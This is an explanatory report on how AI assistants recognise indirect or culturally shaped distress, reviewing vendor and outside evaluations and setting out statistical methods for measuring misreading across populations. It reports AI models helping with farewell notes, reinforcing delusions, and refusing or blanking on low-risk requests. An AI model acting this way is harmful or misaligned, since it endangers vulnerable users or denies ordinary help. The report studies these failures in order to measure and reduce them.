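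A model acting as therapist interviewed each patient in the patient's language. Other models then read the interviews in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed, without seeing the scores. Each language has 66 possible pairs, and guessing would be right half the time. The table gives each judge's accuracy, excluding ties.

| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
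| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Every judge did best in English. The small judges also made worse errors in Hindi and Bengali, more often confusing patients from different severity categories, such as mild and severe. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the two labels weakens the signs of severity, and that a patient made this way needs checking as if it were new.

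The advice is sound, but the small judges probably account for much of the drop in accuracy in Bengali. GPT-4o mini ranked 61 of the 66 Bengali pairs correctly, only two fewer than in English, so the signs of severity must still have been in the text. Llama did no better than guessing on the same interviews. In Mandarin, though, both of the stronger judges lost about nine points, so the simulated patients may be part of the cause. No clinician or native speaker read the interviews, so we can't tell from this study how much of the loss came from the patients rather than the judges.

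Ranking also can't detect a shift that affects everyone equally. If all 12 Bengali patients sounded calmer than their English versions, a judge could still put them in the right order. An assistant trained on those interviews would then learn that severe depression sounds mild in Bengali.

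## What is known from assistants in use

Developers have records of real conversations, so they can learn how distressed people write without simulated patients. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, put this at roughly 1.2 million people.

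The 0.15% figure leaves out users who only hint at suicide. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, but it did not separate the two kinds. If OpenAI broke the 0.15% figure down by country, it would understate distress in places where people tend to hint.

False alarms are hard to avoid because these conversations are so rare. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't give a rate for false alarms or missed cases.

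OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 and estimated that, in actual use, its replies about suicide and self-harm then fell short of the company's standards 65% less often. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automatic grader scored the new version 91% compliant and the previous one 77%. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped with this work by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies and giving advice.

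Clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement could come from differences in where they had practised, but the company doesn't report whether it does.

OpenAI does not split any of these results by language or country. Its clinicians' experience abroad may well have improved its definitions of distress, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT notices distress equally well in Tamil and in English. An overall figure can easily hide poor detection in one language. For example, a detector that finds 60% of at-risk users in one language and 90% in every other would still find 89.4% overall if speakers of the first language made up 2% of at-risk users.

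### Remembering an earlier remark

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update in which a separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier remarks that may matter, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. The update is for cases where a request looks ordinary by itself, such as when someone asks for help with a letter to their sister three days after writing that their family would manage better without them. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

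In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It also doesn't break the results down by language or country.

The update should help with indirect distress, since a hint is easier to interpret alongside what the person wrote before. But the model that writes the summaries still has to detect Monday's remark, or ChatGPT won't have it in later conversations. If the model mistakes a courtesy for despair, that error could also affect later conversations. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it doesn't show how often the system misreads people who complain or joke darkly.

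### Indirect distress as an ambiguous case

Anthropic uses a classifier to scan conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. The support company ThroughLine supplies these services, which cover more than 170 countries and include the Samaritans in Britain and Life Link in Japan. The help is therefore local, but a Japanese user who only hints at suicidal thoughts won't see the banner if the classifier misses the hint.

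Anthropic sorts the messages in its single-message tests into clearly concerning, harmless and ambiguous. Three of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the clearly concerning messages and refused fewer than one in a thousand of the harmless ones. Anthropic counts indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous, along with fiction and research, and gives no score for that group, so these results leave out the messages that matter most here. Even a score for the whole group would be hard to use, because a novelist asking about a character's death needs a different reply from someone who writes "I'm just tired of everything."

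Claude responded appropriately less often in longer conversations. Tests of these conversations checked, among other things, whether it asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic also had newer models take over partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, which users had shared through its feedback button. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. Anthropic doesn't split any of these results by language or country.

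A newer benchmark, MentalHealthBench, may make such comparisons possible. OpenAI built it with more than 80 licensed experts and released it in September 2026 (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. If that is right and the conversations are split equally, each language has about 64, enough to reveal a large gap but not a small one.

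### Distress that comes with a task

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. This was more than most outsiders get, and Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions. Automatic judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

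The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when the model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, models helped with a story even when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes.

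In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models are not good at detecting when distress lies behind a request, and help with the task anyway. Some replies urge the user to seek support and also supply what they asked for. A test that only checked for an expression of concern or a helpline number would count such a reply as a success.

The bereaved employee's email asking for another week off is a milder case of the same difficulty, because helping with it does no harm. A weakness on task-like requests such as this could affect Indian users more than Western users. On Reddit, Indian users asked for practical advice more and wrote less about symptoms, and they may do the same with assistants. Transluce's main comparisons can't test this because they are between models, products and release dates.

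Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. The company mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays about suicide, which 50 clinicians had designed. The models generally handled explicit risk better than cases where the risk was less clear.

Most outside tests, including those of language and culture, use a programming interface instead of the public app. If the apps added effective safeguards, these tests could make assistants look worse than they are. Transluce had special access to compare the two and found that, apart from the crisis banners, the apps were generally no safer.

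### Recognising distress and then helping

*DistressBench*, which Scale AI published in October 2026, scores recognition and help separately. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist for each. The conversations are all in English, and the checklists assume American crisis services. Thirty-eight of the conversations concern cultural or spiritual crises, but they can't show how models handle such crises in other languages.

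The table gives the share of checklist items that models satisfied, weighted by importance. The last column shows the best of the 25 models on each item, which was not always the same model.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
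| Give suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explain that it is no substitute for a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were much better at recognising distress than at reducing it. Even the best model overall missed a recommended resource in 15.9% of the conversations where it had fully recognised the crisis, and the weakest missed one in 69.6%. The overall rate was 35.3%, but when the researchers examined 200 of these failures, they found that 94.5% still offered some route to a human being. If the sample is typical, models offered no such route in about 2% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis.

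Longer replies tended to score higher, partly because they can satisfy more items on a checklist. The top-scoring model wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model. Someone who has just hinted at bad news may not want such a long reply.

The researchers also tested whether models could recognize what they had left out. They showed a model its own reply beside one that satisfied a checklist item it had failed, and asked which was the better message to send. They then showed it the item and asked which reply satisfied it. In cases that made up 85% of the lost marks, the model identified the reply that satisfied the item but had not chosen it as the better message. Models often generated arguments for leaving out resources. This doesn't fully explain the omissions, because choosing between finished replies isn't the same as writing one, but it suggests that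 teaching a model more idioms of distress would do little to reduce them.

Three clinicians who judged the same replies against a checklist agreed least on the items about recognising distress, giving the same verdict on 75.1% of them. Agreement was slightly higher when the user expressed distress indirectly (79.3%) than when they stated it (74.0%), so indirectness doesn't explain the disagreement. The clinicians seem to have differed over whether a reply must name the distress or can just act on it. If a Japanese or Filipino user hopes that a listener will respond without making them admit anything, a tactful reply could fail an item that requires the assistant to name the problem.

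*DistressBench* is also a poor test for false alarms. All but four of its 718 checklists include an item on resources, so a model that gave a crisis line number to every unhappy user would gain marks. One commercial model had the opposite problem and returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide.

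VERA-MH, the test that Bentley and colleagues examined, separately scores whether a chatbot detects possible suicide risk, asks about it directly and guides the user to human care. A missed sign of risk counts against the chatbot as having high potential for harm, and a false alarm as having low potential. That ranking is reasonable for suicide. But a developer who applied it to every kind of unhappiness would have good reason to lower the threshold for showing concern, and people who speak badly of themselves out of modesty would get more unnecessary concern.

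VERA-MH's simulated users range from open to guarded, which should make it useful for studying hints. But clinicians who read 90 of the conversations gave mixed ratings for how realistic the users were and how well they conveyed the intended level of openness. A user who was supposed to hint may therefore have been quite direct.

### 20,000 conversations with Ash

Real conversations avoid that problem. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 of them from Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the audit was not independent. The users had agreed to let researchers use their data.

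Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier can show a banner. To look for failures, the researchers had another language model check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
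|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| The classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources in that conversation | 3 | 0 |

The judge flagged fewer conversations in December partly because the researchers then required three of its four readings to indicate risk, instead of one. In all, the classifier missed 80 conversations with real risk, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

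These results are good, but they are weak evidence about users who express distress most indirectly. No psychologist read the 19,200 conversations that the judge had not flagged. If one in a thousand of those contained a hint that the judge missed, there would be about 19 failures beyond the three the audit found. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their failure rate a lower bound. The judge is itself a language model, so it could miss the same local idioms as the chatbot.

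One user's messages show how much context can help. The user explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours stood for the level of risk, and later wrote only in that code. The classifier missed the meaning, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources. Most people who use an idiom of distress don't explain it first, because they expect others to know it.

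Ash's low failure rate may also come with excessive caution. The researchers asked it factual questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate. Without its extra safeguards, Ash answered directly only 5% of the time, which would frustrate a student writing an essay, while three versions of GPT-5 always did. People who open a mental health app also expect personal questions, but an assistant used mostly for work would bother many of its users if it adopted Ash's threshold for asking them.

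### When users judge the reply

These audits mostly rely on clinicians and judge models to rate replies, and users can disagree with the ratings. In another of the three conversations that counted as failures, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a crisis line number. The user thanked it in a comment, writing that "after talking with her I felt much better and the urge went away". By contrast, the person in crisis whose chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline, the standard resource, found that useless.

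Neither comment shows which reply was safer. The grateful user might have needed the number the following night, although Ash had given it a week earlier and gave it again three days later. But the two comments are a reason to ask users whether they felt understood, as well as to check what the reply contained.

Feedback buttons are a limited way to find out whether an assistant has misread someone, because they collect only what people choose to report. Someone who thinks it rude to complain may be less likely to press one. Suppose an assistant accepts a user's first "No, I'm all right" when the user had hoped it would ask again. The user may write "Thank you, you've been very helpful" and close the window, and the conversation would look like a success in the company's records.

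## How to measure misreading across populations

A company can learn whether a user really was all right only by asking them. A study of misreading also needs a standard for what each message meant, and a way to compare groups that separates how well the assistant understands people from how hard the messages are, how cautious the readers are and how generously people rate. Medicine, psychology and survey research have methods for most of this, and a team with access to willing users could combine them.

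### Choosing the standard

The standard for a correct reading could come from the people who wrote the messages, from readers in the same cultural group, or from clinicians. Writers know how they felt, readers in their group know how people around them would normally understand a message, and clinicians know which signs indicate danger.

Where possible, the team should start by asking the writers, soon after the conversation, how they were feeling when they wrote and what they had hoped the assistant would do. It needs both answers, because the bereaved employee may have been miserable and still have wanted only the email. The answers won't always be candid, since someone who hid their distress from the assistant may also hide it from a questionnaire. If people in one community do this more often, the assistant will seem to miss less distress there than it actually does.

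Readers from the writer's own community show what a listener could reasonably have noticed. If the employee was in despair but ten of these readers saw nothing unusual in the message, the assistant's failure to notice is poor evidence of a cultural misreading. It is much better evidence if eight of the ten noticed the despair and most outsiders didn't. All the readers should see whatever the assistant saw, including the earlier conversation.

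Clinicians, preferably ones who practise in the writer's community, should judge any message that may involve danger, but they have no special knowledge of whether a refusal was a courtesy. If the team has only old posts and can't reach the writers, the best available standard is usually how members of the writers' community read the posts. The team should then report how often the assistant agreed with the community, which is a weaker claim than how often it detected distress.

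### Combining readers who disagree

A majority vote treats every reader as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for medical records, where answers contain errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their model estimates how often each reader makes each kind of mistake. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the result as a confusion matrix, a grid showing how likely a reader is to choose each label when a given label is correct.

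The calculation can start from the majority's labels. It uses them to estimate each reader's error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. Suppose Ana and Ben call a message distressed and Carla doesn't. All three recognise 90% of distressed messages, but Ana and Ben also flag 40% of ordinary ones, while Carla flags only 5%. If half of all messages are distressed, the chance that this one is distressed is

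(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 35%

The majority would have called it distressed, but the model trusts Carla more.

The model assumes that once the true label is fixed, one reader's mistakes don't depend on another's. That assumption fails when readers share a misunderstanding. If four outsiders take a ritual "I'm fine" literally and two in-group readers don't, a model fitted to all six will probably rate the in-group readers as unreliable.

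*Whose Assessment of Distress?* avoided this by fitting the model to each group separately. Its in-group and outsider labels agreed only moderately on severity, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When comparing an in-group reader with the group, it also left out that reader's own judgement, which would have inflated the agreement. With only about four readers per group for each post, the labels were still uncertain.

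A single label doesn't show how much readers agree. A message that 55% of in-group readers call distressed gets the same label as one that all of them call distressed. The team should keep the percentages, and shouldn't count the assistant's uncertainty as an error when a message divides the community. The best response to such a message may be one that suits both readings. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend estimating a separate average for each group of readers, so that the majority's view doesn't hide a small group's.

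### Separating sensitivity from threshold

An assistant may miss more distress in one language because it can't tell distressed messages from ordinary ones, or because it needs stronger evidence before reacting. A single accuracy score can't distinguish these problems. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when models should use a tool. Two models scored 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

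Signal detection theory separates the two problems. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain it in terms of evidence that varies from case to case. Applied here, distressed messages give the assistant more evidence of distress on average than ordinary ones do, but the two ranges overlap. The assistant reacts when the evidence exceeds its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold's position, c, is its distance from the midpoint between them:

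d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate, the share of messages expressing distress that the assistant responds to as distress. F is the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary messages that it responds to as distress. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the assistant can't tell the two kinds of message apart, and a positive c means that it leans towards treating messages as ordinary.

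The table shows this calculation for three invented groups of users. The lower rows are based on 10,000 messages from each group, 1% of them from users in distress.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.53 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Distressed messages missed | 20 | 40 | 40 |
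| False alarms | 990 | 297 | 990 |
| Alerts that are correct | 7% | 17% | 6% |

The assistant misses twice as many distressed messages in Groups B and C as in Group A, but for different reasons. In Group B, it can tell distress from ordinary talk as well as it can in Group A, but it needs more evidence before it labels a message as distressed. In Group C, the main problem is lower sensitivity, meaning that it is less able to tell the two apart. The value of c is also higher in Group C than in Group A, but only because c is measured from the midpoint between the average ordinary message and the average distressed message, which moves when those averages are closer together. Measured from the average ordinary message, the threshold is in the same place for Groups A and C, so their false alarm rates match.

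Groups B and C also need different remedies. If the developer lowered the threshold for Group B until the assistant flagged 10% of ordinary messages, the assistant would catch about 80% of the distressed ones, as it does in Group A. To catch 80% in Group C without improving its sensitivity, it would have to flag about 24% of ordinary messages, so users in Group C need an assistant that better distinguishes their distressed messages from ordinary ones. Dong and colleagues shifted several models' thresholds for using a tool without significantly changing their sensitivity, so developers may be able to fix the two problems separately in practice.

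The share of correct alerts is a poor measure by itself. It is highest in Group B, even though the assistant misses 40% of distressed users there. Overall accuracy is worse still, because an assistant that never detected distress would be right about 99% of these messages.

An assistant doesn't need the same threshold for every response. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they were using different thresholds. Once radiologists discovered this, they learned to examine every image with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Similarly, an assistant might ask who else is around this week on slight evidence of distress, but it should require much more evidence before giving a crisis line number.

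The team could therefore sort replies into four levels: ignoring the remark, leaving an opening, asking directly, and offering crisis help. This gives three thresholds, each with its own hit and false alarm rates. The area under the curve of hit rates plotted against false alarm rates is the chance that a randomly chosen distressed message gets a stronger response than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. If the usual assumptions hold, the area would be about 93% in Group A and 86% in Group C.

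d′ assumes that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in every condition. With unequal spreads, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, so the team should also report the area under the ROC curve. Cacioli also found that temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected both sensitivity and threshold, so the team should keep it the same for every group.

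The form of the question can also distort the threshold. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using a tool would be a mistake, and found that four had seemed reluctant to act mostly because they were biased towards answering "No". *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether models could recognise AI-written text and found that the answers often depended on the order of the options. If the team asks a model for a verdict, it should ask both "Is this person distressed?" and "Is this person all right?", and vary the order of the answer options.

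If the assistant catches all 30 distressed messages in a small sample, z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one message, giving 30.5 out of 31, or 98.4%, and adjusts false alarms the same way. Small samples also make the results imprecise. With 100 distressed and 100 ordinary messages per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ between Groups A and C would run from about 0 to 1.2. With 400 of each, it would run from about 0.3 to 0.9.

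### Making the messages comparable

Group C's messages might be harder for anyone to interpret. To check, the team can calculate d′ for in-group readers on the same messages, using the writers' reports as the standard. If these readers also score about 0.6 lower in Group C than in Group A, the assistant may have no special difficulty with Group C. If they score equally well in both groups, harder messages are unlikely to explain the assistant's lower score.

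The team also needs to choose between translated, adapted and native messages. Translation is fine for a plain statement such as "I haven't slept since Tuesday". For other messages, such as those that test indirect speech, adapted versions are suited to comparing groups and native ones to finding misunderstandings, so the team should report the two sets separately.

Cao and colleagues' English and Mandarin test shows how to adapt items carefully. Three language models each produced a Mandarin version of every constructed item. People scored the versions for fluency, accuracy of meaning and adherence to the instructions, then revised the best one. Cao and colleagues dropped five jokes whose puns would not work in Mandarin, and didn't test any of the models that had helped adapt the items.

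In-group readers should rate each version's severity before the assistant is tested on it. If a faithful translation of "don't worry about me" sounds more serious in one language, the team should remove it from the matched comparison but keep it, because the study is meant to find such differences.

Each sentence should also appear in situations that call for different readings. Dong and colleagues did this with physical objects, asking whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A team could pair "I'm fine, don't worry about me" from someone with a mild cold with the same words from someone who has stopped eating since a funeral. An assistant that ignores the situation will respond the same way to both.

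Every group's test should have a similar mix of easy and difficult messages. Dong and colleagues warn that a threshold (c) calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples, so a c of 0.2 on one team's Persian test can't be compared with a c of 0.5 on another team's Korean test.

### Checking the questionnaires

If writers report their distress on a questionnaire, the questionnaire also needs to be checked for measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning in every group. *A Meeting Report*, which covers a 2018 conference at the OECD, says that international surveys very often fail formal tests of invariance. Averages from different countries may then not be comparable, even if the questionnaire works well within each country.

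Testing for differential item functioning helps find the questions responsible. A question shows it when people in different groups have the same total score but tend to answer that question differently. In the Changsha and Toronto study, Chinese patients reported more depressed mood than Canadians with similar totals for psychological symptoms. They also reported more "suppressed emotions" (no longer reacting to events that would normally affect them). A team that used only those two questions would overestimate the Chinese patients' psychological symptoms relative to the Canadians'.

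One unusual question can also make another look unusual, because both contribute to the total. Hopelessness seemed disproportionately common among the Canadians in the interviews, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Dere and colleagues removed suppressed emotions from the total. A flagged question may be badly translated, or it may reflect a real difference in how people experience distress, so native speakers should review it before anyone deletes it.

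People may also use the same scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, addressed this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Since everyone reads about the same people, differences in those ratings show how respondents use the scale.

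*Experience and Reporting of Postnatal Depression Across Cultures* used vignettes with mothers in Britain and India. One describes a usually cheerful woman, named Jane in English and Lakshmi in Kannada, who can't remember finding anything funny in the last week. If two users both rate their own low mood 3 out of 5, but one rates Lakshmi's 2 and the other rates it 4, the first feels worse than Lakshmi and the second feels better. The simplest correction that King and colleagues describe replaces each user's score with their position relative to the vignette.

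*Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* sets out the two assumptions of the anchoring vignette method. Respondents must understand the vignettes in the same way, and they must judge the invented people by the same standards as themselves. A mother who judges the invented Lakshmi more leniently than herself breaks the second assumption. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions for mobility and memory-related abilities in eight African and Asian countries and found violations between countries.

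Correcting scores with anchoring vignettes can still help. Weiss and Roberts (2018), in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, found that the correction made personality scores from Rwanda and the Philippines more reliable, though it hardly changed their correlations with life satisfaction. It is safest to publish raw and corrected scores together, and to distrust a difference between groups that appears in only one of them. Having in-group readers, outsiders and models rate the same vignettes would show whether one of them applies the label "moderate distress" more readily than the others.

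### Measuring yes, no and thanks

The same measures work for affirmation. To study ritual refusals, the team can have the assistant offer something useful, then ask users who declined whether they had wanted it. Dropping an offer the user wanted is a miss, and repeating one they didn't want is a false alarm. The test needs plenty of sincere refusals, or an assistant that repeats every offer will get the best score.

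To test how an assistant reads muted praise, researchers could ask users who tell it that a draft is "not bad" to rate privately, out of 10, how pleased they were with the draft. The assistant then estimates that rating from the conversation. If users in one group give an average rating of 7 and the assistant's estimates average 4, it is mistaking satisfied people for disappointed ones. The average of estimate minus rating shows whether the assistant's estimates tend to be too high or too low. The average size of the errors, ignoring sign, shows whether errors in opposite directions are cancelling out.

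A "yes" is harder to check. When a user accepts a suggestion to call a doctor, the team can ask what they intended and, a week later, whether they called. Neither answer is enough alone, since people sincerely agree to things and then don't do them. Cao and colleagues' test labels every indirect reply "yes" or "no". A realistic test should also include replies where the right label is "unclear", such as "Yes, thank you, I'll think about it."

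Thumbs and star ratings also depend on response styles, which are habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, while others give top marks unless something has gone badly wrong. Researchers can correct for this by having volunteers in each group rate the same few replies to harmless tasks, including one that readers from that group consider good and one they consider mediocre.

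Suppose both groups give the good reply 4.6 stars on average, but Group 1 gives the mediocre one 3.1 and Group 2 gives it 4.0. An assistant that averages 4.0 stars in everyday use in both groups is 60% of the way from mediocre to good in Group 1, since (4.0 − 3.1) / (4.6 − 3.1) = 0.6, but only mediocre in Group 2. A developer who trained on the raw ratings would think both groups were equally satisfied.

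Thanks need a similar check. If 60% of volunteers in one group thank the assistant for a reply that ignored their question, thanks from that group are weak evidence of approval. The team can also avoid the problem by asking people to choose between two replies, because someone who gives everything five stars still has to pick one. It should also report what share of conversations received any rating, and ask a few specific questions of a random sample of users, including those who never rate replies.

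### Finding messages and people

Keyword searches mostly find distress expressed in words the team already knows. The study should therefore include ordinary messages chosen at random, especially since in-group readers and outsiders differed more on random Reddit posts than on posts selected for signs of distress. Many of these messages should be requests for help with emails, recipes or spreadsheets, because people can express distress while asking for something practical.

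If 1% of messages are distressed, people would have to read about 40,000 randomly sampled messages to find 400 distressed ones. They could read fewer by screening the messages first, then reading all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the screen flags 1,000 of 20,000 messages, and people read all of these and a random 950 of the other 19,000. Each of the 950 represents 20 messages, so three distressed ones among them would imply that the screen missed about 60. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175, so a serious study would need a larger sample of the unflagged messages.

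The number of people matters as well as the number of messages. If 20 people each contribute 20 messages, and messages from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 messages give about as much information as 83 from different people:

400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 83

Confidence intervals should account for having several messages from the same person, for instance by resampling people instead of single messages. *Represented but misread* did something similar with groups of texts from the same source.

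Within each language, the team should recruit people of different ages, regions and social classes, and let them describe their own backgrounds. It should publish the spread of individual results as well as the averages. If Tamil speakers differ from one another much more than the average Tamil speaker differs from the average English speaker, an assistant that applies a special rule for Tamil would misread many of them.

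Evaluators should record what the assistant infers separately from how it replies, since models can infer a user's background and still not use it.

### Using models as judges

Language models can judge far more replies than people can, but they may be worse at it in some languages, as the simulated interviews with depressed patients showed. Leaving ties out of the accuracy scores, as Xu and Abdullah did, can hide part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B had 14 ties, mostly in Bengali and Hindi. Reports should give the number of ties for each language.

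A small sample of human ratings can correct a model judge's overall figures. Suppose the model flags 12% of 10,000 replies as ignoring a user's distress. Native speakers read a random 500 of the 10,000 and flag 8%, while the model flags 13% of the same 500. The model's rate is 5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 12% minus 5 points, or 7%. The sample has to include replies the model didn't flag, or it can't show what the model missed.

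Mehrotra and colleagues tested this kind of correction on ratings of offensive comments. Confidence intervals based only on GPT-5.2's ratings, without examples in the prompt, contained the human average about 12% of the time across three age groups, compared with 95% of the time with the correction. They also collected more human ratings from the groups where they expected the model to be least accurate. A team could do the same for languages, using more human checking for Bengali than for English if the judge is less accurate in Bengali.

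### Protecting the people studied

A dataset that links distress to nationality, religion or language could help an employer or a government single people out. The team should therefore ask permission before using private conversations, and shouldn't guess a user's ethnicity from their name or writing. It should store background details separately from the messages. Even with names removed, a message about a particular funeral in a small community may identify its writer. People who agree to take part may be more open than those who refuse, so the team should publish the refusal rate for each group.

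Publishing only totals protects people's privacy but makes the results harder to check. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), which compares social media posts with surveys, releases only yearly figures for each country. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the measures mean the same thing in different places. According to the paper, its country rankings may mix real differences with classifier errors, translation, response styles and norms about what people say in public. A team could first use individual records to check whether the measures are comparable, let independent researchers repeat the checks under supervision, and then publish totals that leave out very small groups.

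### What to report

| Subject | What to publish for each group |
|---|---|
| Standard | Results by writers' reports, in-group readers and clinicians, shown separately |
| Readers | Number, background, agreement, and the share choosing each label |
| Messages | How many are translated, adapted or native, and how the team selected them |
| Distress | Hits, false alarms, d′, c and area under the curve, with confidence intervals |
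| Everyday effect | Share of messages that are distressed, and share of alerts that are correct |
| Human comparison | The same measures for in-group readers and outsiders |
| Questionnaires | Questions that work differently between groups, and scores before and after correction |
| Affirmation | Errors on refusals, muted praise and "yes", shown separately |
| User ratings | Share of conversations rated, and scores before and after correction |
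| Variation | Number of people, spread of individual results, and differences by age and region |
| Model judges | Errors and ties found by native speakers, including errors in replies the judge passed |
| Privacy | Consent and refusal rates, who can see the messages, and the smallest group reported |
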